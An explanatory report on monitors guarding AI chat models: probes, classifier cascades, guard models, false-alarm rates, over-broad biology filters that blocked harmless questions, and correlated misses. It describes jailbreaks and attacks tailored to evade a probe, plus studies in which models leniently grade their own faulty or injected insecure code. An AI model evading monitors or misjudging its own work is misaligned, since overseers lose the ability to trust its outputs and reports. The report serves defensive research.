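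To reduce compute, the cascade has a classifier about a third as large read every exchange and pass the suspicious ones, roughly a tenth, to the better classifier, which decides. No single attack in the bounty answered all eight questions. But Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that experts working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade, using automated tools and a great deal of effort. The zero in the table therefore shows only that the people who took part didn't find a universal jailbreak in the time they had and for the money on offer.

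The final system withstood an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks. Its one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find, and no strategy got the system to answer all eight questions in even half the detail of an undefended model.

### A monitor inside the guarded model

The new part of the final system is a linear probe, a very small classifier that doesn't read text at all. A language model processes each token in a series of layers, and every layer produces a list of numbers, its activations. The guarded model has to compute these anyway, and the probe uses them to estimate whether the exchange is harmful:

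*z*ₜ = *w* · *a*ₜ + *b*

*p*ₜ = σ(*z*ₜ)

*a*ₜ is the list of activations at token *t*, taken from all the layers, and *w* is a list of weights of the same length. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the results and adds a constant *b* to get *z*. The function σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*z*)) turns *z* into a probability. A *z* of −4 gives about 2%, 0 gives 50% and 2 gives 88%. Training sets only *w* and *b*.

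A probe needs very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on Gemma 3 27B, a mid-sized model from Google, would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate monitor with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion.

A simple probe of this kind makes too many mistakes, so the team changed its training in two ways. The first change averages *z* over a sliding window of 16 tokens:

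*z̄*ₜ = (*z*ₜ + *z*ₜ₋₁ + … + *z*ₜ₋₁₅) / 16

A single odd word can produce a very high *z* in a harmless text, whereas a dangerous answer usually stays dangerous for many words. If one token has a *z* of 20 and the 15 before it have −4, the average over all 16 is −2.5, a probability of only 8%. Much longer windows worked less well. In use, the probe keeps a running average that favours recent tokens, because this requires storing only one number.

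The other change concerns the loss, the penalty that training tries to make as small as possible. It deals with the same difficulty that the answer classifier had in 2025, namely that each training example has one label but the probe must give a verdict at every token. Imagine two conversations with the same harmless opening, only one of which later turns to weapons. They have opposite labels. If every token counted equally, training would push the probe towards 50% throughout the opening, although nothing harmful has happened yet. The team therefore gives each token its own weight *q*ₜ:

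loss = Σₜ *q*ₜ · ℓₜ

*q*ₜ = exp(*z̄*ₜ / τ) / Σᵢ exp(*z̄*ᵢ / τ)

The penalty ℓₜ for a single token is −log σ(*z̄*ₜ) if the conversation is harmful and −log(1 − σ(*z̄*ₜ)) if it is harmless. The constant τ sets how strongly the weights favour tokens with a high *z̄*, and the team used τ = 1. With that value, a token where *z̄* is 2 counts about 400 times as much as one where it is −4. In the harmful conversation, the probe can therefore score the opening as harmless with almost no penalty, as long as it gives the harmful part a high score. In the harmless conversation, any token with a high score gets most of the weight and a large penalty. The large penalty is appropriate because a single false alarm would cut off the rest of the answer.

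The 2025 running maximum was meant to solve the same problem, but it corrected only one token per answer. The weighted loss spreads the correction over all the suspicious tokens and did better in a direct comparison.

Cunningham and colleagues tested a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier red-teaming. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded, which was better than the cascade's smaller classifier and almost as good as its larger one, which the team had built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The probe did worse without the averaging, the weights or some of the layers. It flagged more harmless science questions than the separate classifiers did. Because the attacks were recordings, nobody had a chance to adapt them to the probe.

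In the final system, the probe follows every exchange and calls in a separate classifier when its score gets too high. The system then combines both scores:

*z* = 0.55 · *z*(probe) + 0.45 · *z*(classifier)

In the recorded tests, a combination of this kind stopped more attacks than either part alone. But a probe's weights are specific to one model's activations, so the developer has to train a new probe for every model, and a company that only rents access to a chat model can't build one. *PGuard* (2026) calls such monitors native, as opposed to external monitors, which are separate models that read the text.

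### Guard models that anyone can download

Most companies that build a chat service can't use Anthropic's classifiers, but they can download an open-weight guard model, one whose parameters the developer has published. An early example is Meta's Llama Guard from 2023. According to *TRACE* (2026), it had 7 billion parameters and Meta trained it on 13,997 examples. The Chinese company Alibaba used 1.19 million examples to train Qwen3Guard, which it released in September 2025.

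Qwen3Guard has a fixed list of harm categories, which its developers chose before training. It can label a text safe, unsafe or controversial. The company using it decides whether to allow controversial texts, but has little other control over what counts as harmful. For example, a video game forum that wants to remove tips for cheating can't use Qwen3Guard to find them. It would have to collect examples and train its own classifier.

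A traditional classifier has to infer the rules from texts that people have labelled according to them. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes the alternative, models with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters that read a written policy together with the text and reason about how the policy applies before giving a verdict. With these models, the forum could write its cheating policy and use it the same day.

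This resembles the instructed monitors of the previous section, except that OpenAI trained the models for the job. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test that gave each model several policies at once and counted a text as correct only if the model applied every policy correctly. The larger guard model scored 46.3% and the smaller one 43.6%. Both did clearly better than the general model from which OpenAI had made the larger guard, which scored 32.5%. Safety Reasoner, OpenAI's internal monitor, had the best score, 52.2%.

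### The guard models of 2026

*Shieldstral* (2026) describes a model of the same name from the French company Mistral, with only 3 billion parameters. The user writes each rule as a yes-or-no question, such as whether a text promotes physical violence. The model doesn't reason before answering. A program reads off the raw scores that the model gives to "yes" and "no" as its next word, and calculates

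score = exp(*z*(yes)) / (exp(*z*(yes)) + exp(*z*(no)))

This is close to what a reader of Armstrong and Gorman's post had proposed in 2022.

Mistral trained Shieldstral on about 54 million examples, many of which pair one text with two questions. A text about setting fire to a house might come with a question about violence, where the right answer is yes, and a question about a related category that the text doesn't violate, where the right answer is no. The model can't get both right just by detecting that the text is harmful, so it has to use the question. Like the two sides of Anthropic's constitution, the pairs teach the model what a rule does and doesn't cover.

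In an experiment during development, the model recognised 46% of the violations of rules it hadn't seen before when trained only on public safety data. After Mistral added 4.4 million generated examples, most of them in such pairs, it recognised 95%, though it also raised more false alarms. Giving a model a policy is therefore not enough to make the model follow it. This may be why papers describe Llama Guard 4, Meta's 2025 version, differently. *OwlSight* (2026) supplied it with a custom category through its official template, while *Shieldstral* lists it among the models with fixed rules.

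Developers usually compare guard models by their F1 score, which combines two percentages. Precision is the share of flagged texts that really are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful texts that the model flags. Then

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

so a model needs both to score well. On a broad set of text benchmarks, Mistral measured an average F1 of 84.9% for Shieldstral and the same for the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard. On a test with unfamiliar rules, gpt-oss-safeguard led by 94.1% to 91.3%, but it writes out its reasoning first and is much slower. Mistral made one of the two models and designed the test of unfamiliar rules, so an independent comparison would be worth having.

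Other developers have taken a similar approach. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety, released in June 2026, has one mode with standard categories and another for custom policies. In October, two smaller companies released models that apply several written rules to a text in one pass. Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak (2026) present Musubi's PolicyLM in *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models*, and Zentropi presents CoPE-B-S1 in *Meet CoPE-B-S1* (2026).

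Models with fixed categories remain competitive where the categories fit. In *RealGuard* (2026), the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard reached an F1 of 91.1% at judging answers on two benchmarks, slightly higher than the 8-billion-parameter version. That figure isn't comparable with Mistral's 84.9%, which covers more and different tests. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that a single F1 score can hide a poorly placed threshold. Qwen3Guard was the best on average of the models it compared at ranking harmful texts above harmless ones, but on two collections of prompts it had a lower F1 than a competitor because its fixed threshold didn't suit them. A company that installs such a model should check the threshold on its own traffic.

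These scores can't be compared with Anthropic's red-team counts. They measure how often a guard model agrees with the labels on a fixed set of texts, and some of the labels are debatable. The bounties measured how long people took to get past the classifiers when they could try again after every failure. Attackers can also download an open-weight guard model and practise against it in private, which they can't do with Anthropic's classifiers.

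Training a classifier still works better when a company has enough examples and a rule that seldom changes. OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled texts can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, which works from the policy alone. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI uses small trained classifiers to pick out relevant texts, which Safety Reasoner then judges against the written policy.

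## False alarms, cost and what follows a block

When Pisano and colleagues tested Bergeron, one in five prompts was an attack, whereas almost everything people write on a public chat service is harmless. So even if a monitor does well on a test set, most of its alarms in use can be false, and the developer has to decide what should happen after each alarm.

### Why most flags are false

Suppose a chat service handles 1,000,000 exchanges, of which 20 are harmful, and its monitor catches 18 of the 20. Suppose also that the monitor's false positive rate, the share of harmless exchanges it flags, is 0.05%. It then flags about 500 of the 999,980 harmless exchanges, so only 18 of its roughly 518 flags, or 3.5%, are right. At a false positive rate of 0.38%, it would flag about 3,800 harmless exchanges, and only 0.5% of its flags would be right.

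The 20 is an invented number. The two rates echo figures that Anthropic's researchers reported for their classifiers of 2026 and 2025.

The share of flags that are right is the monitor's precision. If *h* is the share of exchanges that are harmful, *r* the share of those that the monitor catches (its recall) and *f* its false positive rate, then

precision = *h* · *r* / (*h* · *r* + (1 − *h*) · *f*)

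When *h* is tiny, catching more of the harmful exchanges barely raises precision. A monitor that caught all 20 would have a precision of 3.8%. Halving the false positive rate instead would nearly double precision, to 6.7%. For half of the flags to be right, the monitor could raise only 18 false alarms in a million exchanges.

The precision also depends on how many people are trying to misuse the service:

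| Harmful exchanges per million | Caught | Flags that are right, at a false positive rate of 0.05% | Flags that are right, at 0.38% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 3.5% | 0.5% |
| 200 | 180 | 26% | 4.5% |
| 2,000 | 1,800 | 78% | 32% |

The monitor is equally good in every row. A company therefore can't assume that precision measured on a test set full of attacks will hold for its own traffic. The F1 scores that developers publish for guard models have the same limitation, because F1 is calculated from precision and recall.

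Whether 3.5% is too low depends on what happens after a flag. At the lower rate, the monitor raises about 28 false alarms for every harmful exchange it catches, and at the higher rate about 210. If a flag only sends the exchange to a better monitor, 28 false alarms take a little extra computing. If a flag leads to a refusal, 28 people go without an answer, which may be acceptable when the aim is to stop help with a weapon. But a company that closed an account at the first flag could lock out 28 innocent customers for each guilty one.

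### What the reported rates measure

In a sample of 5,000 conversations on Claude's website, Sharma and colleagues found that their 2025 classifiers raised the share of refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. These classifiers covered only chemical weapons. When the team used the same methods for a monitor that also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the false positive rate was about 1.74%.

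Cunningham and colleagues measured the 0.05% by running their final system on real requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 2025 to the start of January 2026. This was a shadow deployment, meaning that the system scored live traffic but its verdicts had no effect on users. The figure is the share of all requests that the system flagged. It includes any harmful requests flagged, but these are probably too rare to change the figure much.

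Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% with the earlier 0.38%, which makes the new system look almost eight times better. They also rebuilt the older design and measured its flags on real traffic, and this comparison is much less flattering:

| System | Computing needed (older design = 100) | Share of real traffic flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers (older design) | 100 | 0.073% |
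| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with a linear probe | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final system flagged about a third less than the rebuilt older design, but more than the two designs in between. Much of the improvement since 2025 probably came from stricter limits on false alarms. In 2025, the team accepted up to 0.5% extra refusals on longer conversations from the WildChat collection, and up to 5% refusals on single questions. The 2026 team set its limit at 0.1%. The new design mainly added better resistance to attacks and a much lower cost.

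An average over all traffic also doesn't show who gets the false alarms. Sharma and colleagues found that the increase in refusals was more noticeable on chemistry questions. If 1% of exchanges were about chemistry and all the false alarms fell on them, an overall false alarm rate of 0.05% would mean a rate of 5% on chemistry questions. A chemist who asked 20 questions a day would then get about one false alarm a day, while most other users would never see one.

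### The cost of reading everything

Monitors also use computing power. By Sharma and colleagues' estimate, their 2025 classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the guarded model. A cascade reduces this cost. If its cheap first stage costs *c*₁ per exchange, the better second stage costs *c*₂, and the first stage escalates a share *e* of the exchanges to the second, the average cost per exchange is

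cost = *c*₁ + *e* · *c*₂

If the first stage costs a third as much per exchange as the second and escalates 10% of exchanges, the cascade costs 0.333 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.433, or 43%, of what it would cost to send every exchange to the second stage. The first stage accounts for 77% of the cascade's cost (0.333 of 0.433), the same share that Cunningham and colleagues report for their cascade of two exchange classifiers.

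So most of the money goes to the cheap stage. The cascade would cost 33% even if it escalated nothing, and if it escalated more than two thirds of the exchanges, the company would do better to drop it. To save much more, a developer needs a cheaper first stage, such as the nearly free linear probe in the final system, which escalated about 5.5% of traffic. Setting *c*₁ to zero gives a cost of 5.5%, about an eighth of the 43%, which matches the roughly eightfold saving over the earlier cascade that Cunningham and colleagues report.

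The final system needs about one-fortieth as much computing as the single exchange classifier. The cascade accounts for only part of this reduction, since a newer second-stage classifier and more efficient software had already cut computing to a third. If the older design still added 23.7% to the guarded model's computing, the final system would add less than 1%. This estimate is rough because both the guarded models and the classifiers have changed since 2025.

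False alarms matter less at the first stage of a cascade than at the second, because they only lead to a second reading. Out of a million exchanges, the probe escalates about 55,000 and the full system flags about 500, so the second stage clears 99% of what it receives. But the second stage never receives a harmful exchange that the first stage misses. If each stage catches 95% of the harmful exchanges it receives, the cascade catches only about 90%. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the first threshold in their cascade of two exchange classifiers so that the vast majority of attacks from earlier red-teaming would trigger a second reading.

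According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Anthropic now uses a cascade with a probe as its first stage to check for cyberattacks in Claude Opus 5.

### What happens to a flagged request

*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) presents two products with the same underlying model. Fable is Anthropic's strongest public model, and anyone can use it. Mythos is for organisations that Anthropic has approved for work in cybersecurity or biomedical research, and it has looser safeguards in those fields.

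Anthropic's help page lists what Fable's classifiers look for:

| Subject | Examples | What follows a flag |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Writing malware or tools for attacks | Claude Opus 4.8 answers |
| Dual-use biology, which can serve both medicine and weapons | Virology, toxicology, drug design | Claude Opus 5 answers |
| Building the most advanced language models | Systems for large-scale training, chip design | Claude Opus 5 answers |
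| Extracting the model's private reasoning | Attempts to expose its summarised thinking | No answer |

The checks cover files, memory and search results as well as the user's own messages. After a switch, the Claude app stays with Opus for the rest of the conversation unless the user returns to Fable. The text that triggered the switch is still in the conversation and may trigger it again, so Anthropic suggests editing the message first. Users who don't want an answer from Opus can turn off automatic switching, in which case a flag pauses the conversation.

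Anthropic runs classifiers on Opus 5 as well, which also check everything the model reads, so a request that Fable's safeguards block can be blocked again if it is sent to Opus instead.

A false alarm can also cost the customer money. If Fable's classifiers stop a biology question before any answer appears, Anthropic still charges pay-by-use customers in order to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards. It doesn't charge for cybersecurity requests stopped at that point, because by September 2026 it had found more false positives in cybersecurity than in biology. If Opus, a weaker model, then answers the question, Anthropic charges separately for that answer, with a credit for some of the repeated processing.

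Companies that build products on Fable have to set up the fallback themselves. Until they do, a flagged request returns a refusal. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes the trouble this caused for independent testers of Fable 5. Those who connected to the model directly got refusals unless they had enabled the fallback. Those who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, got answers to flagged requests from Opus, but the tool recorded the switch in a separate log, so a tester who didn't check it could credit Fable with Opus's work.

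### The biology filter of June 2026

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it sent most questions about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8. Its classifiers for earlier models had blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. Anthropic said it no longer trusted such a narrow filter because well-resourced attackers might want help with dangerous research that goes beyond those questions, and because the models had become much better at practical science.

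Gene therapy can use viruses to carry genes into a patient's cells. In one test, Anthropic had models predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of such a virus's outer shell. Anthropic hadn't trained its Mythos-class models, which include Fable, for this task, but they did better than sophisticated models built for work on proteins. The same ability could help somebody design a dangerous virus.

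Anthropic said that refining the filter before releasing the model would have delayed the release by weeks or months. The broad filter let people in other fields use Fable while that work continued. Dianne Penn, a product manager at Anthropic, said the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*.

The fallback made this choice bearable. After a false alarm, the user gets an answer from Opus instead of a refusal and loses only the difference between the two models, so a developer can accept many more false alarms for each harmful exchange caught. But that difference matters more to some users than to others. Somebody who wants to understand a blood test may not notice it, while a drug designer may have come to Fable because of it, since Anthropic's own protein designers had used Mythos 5 to speed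 up parts of their work about tenfold.

### The complaints

One day after the launch, Claburn (2026) wrote in *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* that customers were getting refusals to harmless questions. Mike Famulare, who models diseases at an institute within the Gates Foundation, had run into the problem in Claude Code. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks "Hello" in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* cites his report when describing switches on the first turn.

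Anthropic had announced that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This isn't directly comparable with a rate per exchange, because a session can contain many exchanges. If a monitor flags 0.05% of harmless exchanges independently of one another, the chance of at least one false alarm in a session of 100 exchanges is

1 − (1 − 0.0005)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9%

A very precise monitor could in principle block 5% of sessions if the sessions were very long, but session length can't explain blocks on the first turn. The average also didn't reflect the experience of biologists, who were normally blocked.

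The sharpest criticism was of a limit that users couldn't see. *Behold Mythos!*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, says that when users asked Fable 5 about building advanced AI, the system at first made the model's help less effective without telling them. It did this by, for instance, altering the prompt or steering the model's internal activations. Dean W. Ball, an AI policy analyst, called this "shockingly hostile". Anthropic soon replaced the hidden limit with a refusal or a fallback, and promised to tell users in either case.

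Hiding a limit helps a developer because attackers who don't know they have triggered a check will find it harder to get around. But users can't report a false alarm they don't know about, and they may rely on the poor answer. Since user reports are one of the ways Anthropic finds errors in its filters, hiding the limit would also have made it harder to fix.

The Batch's editors still objected to the filter on AI development after the change, comparing it to Microsoft forbidding people to use Windows to build competing products. Their objection is less about false alarms than about who decides what a monitor should block, since such a filter can protect Anthropic's business as well as the public. They did think it reasonable to offer a restricted public version alongside a fully capable one while security teams prepared for the new models.

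### A narrower filter

Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 later in June over a jailbreak and restored it by 1 July with a new classifier, as Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. The biology filter stayed broad until August. To narrow it, Anthropic rewrote the constitution it uses to train the classifier, describing harmless uses in detail. It asked internal and external experts for comments, then produced new training data and retrained the classifier. It also checked that the new version still generally caught harmful requests and dual-use research.

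The 6 August update reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. Fable can now explain lab results and symptoms, help students with biology and support doctors with more of their clinical work. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus.

If the tests compared the two classifiers on the same requests, the 85% also shows how broad the first classifier was. For every 100 requests it sent to Opus, the new one sends 15, including all the harmful and dual-use requests that both versions catch. At least 85 of the original 100 were therefore questions that Fable may now answer. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes the figure more narrowly, as 85% fewer flags on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. If that description is right, total fallbacks fell by less than 85%.

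Most of these early blocks followed the classifier's rules, because Anthropic had chosen to block some questions that were very likely harmless as a safety margin. The August update changed both the rules and the classifier's ability to apply them. Anthropic says the new classifier is better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones, but its announcement gives no miss rate for either version. It is therefore unclear how much of the improvement came from greater accuracy and how much from leniency, as with the rewritten rules of Watson and colleagues' superego.

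The cybersecurity filter changed in a similar way. With Fable 5.1, released in September, Anthropic began to allow searches for software vulnerabilities, but not the writing of programs that exploit them. Claude Code users could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session, again partly because Anthropic allowed more uses.

Fable 5.2, released in November, still has both filters. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* tells customers to expect many biology and cybersecurity questions to go to Opus, and the help page advises against using Fable models for professional biology research or drug development. Professionals can instead apply to the Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic developed with the US government. The program gives approved participants access to Mythos with safeguards designed for professional research.

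This program relies on knowing who is asking because the text of a request seldom reveals what the person intends. Vetting also lowers the share of requests that are harmful. If only two in a million requests from approved laboratories were harmful, and a monitor had 90% recall and a false positive rate of 0.05%, fewer than one in 250 of its flags would be correct. Keeping the public filter for these laboratories would block a great deal of medical research and catch very little misuse.

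## Whether two models miss the same things

The last of the four claims for a separate monitor was that an attacker must fool both models with the same input. This is true of any monitor that can block, but the second model adds little protection if the inputs that fool the first usually fool it too.

### The chance that both miss

A guarded model misses an attack when it answers a harmful request, and a monitor misses it when it lets the exchange pass. If *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the shares of attacks that the two models miss, the chance that both miss the same attack is

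*m*₁ · *m*₂ + ρ · √(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁) · *m*₂(1 − *m*₂))

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, apply this formula to safeguards stacked around a chat model. The symbol ρ is the correlation between the misses. It is 0 if a miss by one model makes a miss by the other no more likely, and 1 if both miss exactly the same attacks. If each model misses 5% of attacks and the correlation is 0.5, the chance is

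0.05 · 0.05 + 0.5 · √(0.05 · 0.95 · 0.05 · 0.95) = 0.0025 + 0.02375 ≈ 2.6%

| Correlation | Both models miss | Share of the guarded model's misses that the monitor also misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 0.73% | 14.5% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 5% | 100% |

A correlation of only 0.1 nearly triples the joint misses. At 0.5, the monitor stops about half of the attacks that beat the guarded model, instead of 95%. All three numbers depend on the set of attacks as well as on the models.

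### One model in both roles

A model used as a monitor can catch prompts that jailbreak the same model when it is used for chat. Armstrong and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B, as a monitor, blocked 99.8% of the distorted prompts that had jailbroken it as a chat model, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet blocked all of those that had jailbroken Claude. In one example, Llama as a chat model suggested ways to spread a virus, but as a monitor it blocked the prompt and explained the danger.

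Armstrong and colleagues explain this by a conflict between getting a harmful answer from the guarded model and hiding the request's meaning from the monitor. A prompt clear enough for the guarded model to answer is usually clear enough for the monitor to judge. Garbling the prompt further may hide its meaning from the monitor, but it tends to hide it from the guarded model too.

This reasoning applies best to attacks that disguise the request, and less well when the monitor interprets the request correctly but doesn't classify it as harmful. The three successful jailbreaks that a monitor missed were all fairly readable. Two were the one-sided political articles mentioned earlier. The third asked where to find workshops in Johannesburg that dismantle stolen cars, and Llama's recommendations included the city's chamber of commerce.

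The same data allow a rough test of whether the misses are independent. If they are, a monitor should miss prompts that jailbroke Llama at the same rate as prompts that failed to. Llama as a monitor missed two of 1,000 successful prompts and none of 1,000 failed ones, while Claude missed one successful prompt and five failed ones. Both differences could easily be due to chance, so the results are compatible with independence but can't establish it.

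The two monitors seemed to share a weakness. Each missed exactly one of 1,590 distorted prompts, and it was the same one. If each had missed one at random, the chance of a match would have been 1 in 1,590. The evidence is a single prompt, but the monitors came from different companies and differed greatly in size.

### Five hundred times harder

The estimate that this monitor makes Best-of-N jailbreaking about 500 times harder is based on its 99.8% block rate. If the monitor lets through one successful distortion in 500, the attacker needs about 500 times as many tries. The "roughly 99.7%" that Armstrong and colleagues also mention would mean about 330 times as many. The 95% confidence interval for the 99.8% runs from 99.28% to 99.98%, which corresponds to between about 140 and 5,000 times as many tries.

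The calculation also assumes that the monitor is equally likely to catch every request. The set of 1,590 prompts contained ten versions of each request, and both monitors missed the same version of one request. For that request, the monitor may have made the attack only about ten times harder, though ten versions are too few to measure this well. For requests it always recognises, it could make the attack far more than 500 times harder.

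The estimate comes from a fixed set of attacks. An attacker who can see which prompts the monitor blocks can search for ones that beat both models, and the 99.8% figure is little help in predicting how long that search would take. But multiplying 10,000 tries by 500 gives five million, and the monitor would flag nearly all of them. A company that logs its flags should notice the attempts long before the attack succeeds.

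### A probe and a classifier

Cunningham and colleagues tested whether monitors of different kinds complement each other. They compared pairs of monitors on recorded attacks and averaged the two scores in each pair. One pair consisted of two external classifiers, one about three times the size of the other. The second pair consisted of the larger classifier and a linear probe, which reads the guarded model's activations.

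Combining the two classifiers helped only modestly. The probe and the classifier together did substantially better than either alone, so they let through well under the 1.4% of attacks that beat the probe by itself. This pair also used less compute.

To find out why, the team compared how the monitors ranked the attacks from least to most suspicious. The probe's ranking differed more from the classifier's than the two classifiers' rankings differed from each other. All three monitors were trained on the same exchanges, and the probe was even trained to match another classifier's scores. The most likely reason for the larger difference is therefore that the probe reads activations, while the classifiers read text.

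The team chose the weights for each pair using the same attacks it tested on, which makes the results look slightly too good. This probably matters little, because equal weights did nearly as well for the probe and the classifier. A more important limitation is that the attackers hadn't adapted to the probe. Alotaibi and Ahmed built a simpler probe that, given one harmful and one harmless prompt, scored the harmful one higher 93% of the time, but it blocked none of the attacks that a program had tailored to it.

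### Twenty-seven programs

Engineers had met the same problem in ordinary software. In N-version programming, proposed in 1978, several people separately write versions of the same program, and a computer runs them all and uses the majority's output. The method should be very reliable if the versions fail independently.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each version had to pass 200 tests to enter the experiment, then ran on a million random cases.

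Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases. On two cases, eight programs failed at once.

As far as anyone knows, the students hadn't copied from one another, and the shared failures involved both universities. They made similar mistakes on the same hard parts of the problem. Four of them, for instance, assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which fails when the computer rounds its numbers. Some supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The experiment covered one small program,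 and they concluded that the method may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it is useless.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI in place of the students. Agents running models from several companies wrote 69 programs in three programming languages, and 48 passed the entry tests. They failed together on 429 cases, compared with 115 expected. Many made the same geometrical mistake, drawing a circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle containing them.

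Yet voting still helped. A single program failed on 387 cases on average, while a group of three deciding by majority failed on 131. The worst single program failed on 10,469 cases, and the worst group on 419. Voting removed most of the mistakes unique to one program, but not those that two members of a group shared.

### How difficulty links the errors

Two models can have correlated misses without having anything in common, simply because some attacks are harder to recognise than others. Suppose that 90% of attacks are easy and each model misses 1% of them, while 10% are hard and each model misses 41%. Each then misses 5% overall. Suppose also that the misses are independent within each group. The chance that both miss is

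0.9 · 0.01² + 0.1 · 0.41² ≈ 1.7%

This joint miss rate is almost seven times the 0.25% expected if two models that each miss 5% of attacks did so independently, and corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3 between their misses. An attacker who can tell which attacks are hard will use only those, and 17% of them will get past both models.

Alotaibi and Ahmed looked for this effect in a stack of seven safeguards around Vicuna 7B, an older open-weight chat model. They attacked each safeguard separately with 100 harmful requests and recorded which requests got through. They also ran the same attack twice on the model with no safeguards. The results of the two runs had a correlation of 0.62, because some requests were easier to get answered than others. No pair of safeguards had a correlation clearly above that. Excluding the guard model, differences in the difficulty of the requests explained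 71% of the association between the safeguards.

These correlations measure whether safeguards fail on the same requests. The attack wrote a different prompt for each safeguard, so two safeguards can both fail on a request even if each would have caught the prompt that beat the other. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore also attacked the whole stack. Wherever they had enough data to compare, more attacks succeeded than they had calculated from the safeguards' separate results. The stack also refused 83% of harmless test requests, compared with the 60% they had calculated.

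The guard model alone cut successful attacks from 74% to 3%, while five of the other six safeguards made no measurable difference. However, the guard model let through 19% of attacks of a second kind. Counting safeguards may therefore greatly overstate how varied they are.

### Mistakes that language models share

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, answered by 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong answers. On another set, with 349 models and more options per question, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks.

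Models from the same company agreed on errors 2 to 7 percentage points more often after the team accounted for other factors. A shared architecture added almost 8 points in the collection where the team could check it. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when their companies and architectures differed.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result with a different measure:

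similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Similarity measures how much more often two models agree than they would by chance, meaning if they were independent but had the same accuracies. A similarity of 0 means the models agree no more often than chance, and 1 means they always agree. The measure also accounts for each model's confidence in each answer. Across 130 models, similarity between models from different developers rose with capability.

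Goel and colleagues then had nine models grade the answers of 39 others without seeing the correct solutions. The graders gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of the higher marks were deserved, because the more similar models were often more accurate. After the team controlled for accuracy, correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained. One large Qwen model, made by Alibaba, judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a large Llama model 67% of the time, although the Llama model was clearly better on the multiple-choice version of the questions.

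A grader is likely to mark a mistake as correct if it would have made the same mistake. Adding more graders doesn't always help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions.

These numbers can't be used directly in the formula for joint misses. They concern exam questions, and Kim and colleagues' 60% is the chance that two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. A monitor that can only pass or block has one way to miss an attack, so that figure doesn't apply to monitors. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) is more relevant because it tested chat models and filters on the same jailbreaks. Two Llama models resisted most of the attacks, but the attacks that beat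 them were also more likely to get past the filters, which is the positive correlation a developer has reason to fear.

### Judging its own work

When one model fills both roles, it may also be too lenient in judging its own answers or actions. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate code and the actions of agents. The models were more lenient when the work appeared in the conversation as their own earlier output than when a user presented the same work in a new conversation.

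In one test, the models rated software repairs they had written. When they did this in a new conversation, a working repair scored higher than a faulty one 99% of the time. When a model wrote and rated a repair in the same response, this fell to 89%, mainly because faulty repairs got higher scores. In another test, a model was five times as likely to approve insecure code that it had written after reading a planted instruction. Giving the models more room to reason did not reliably help.

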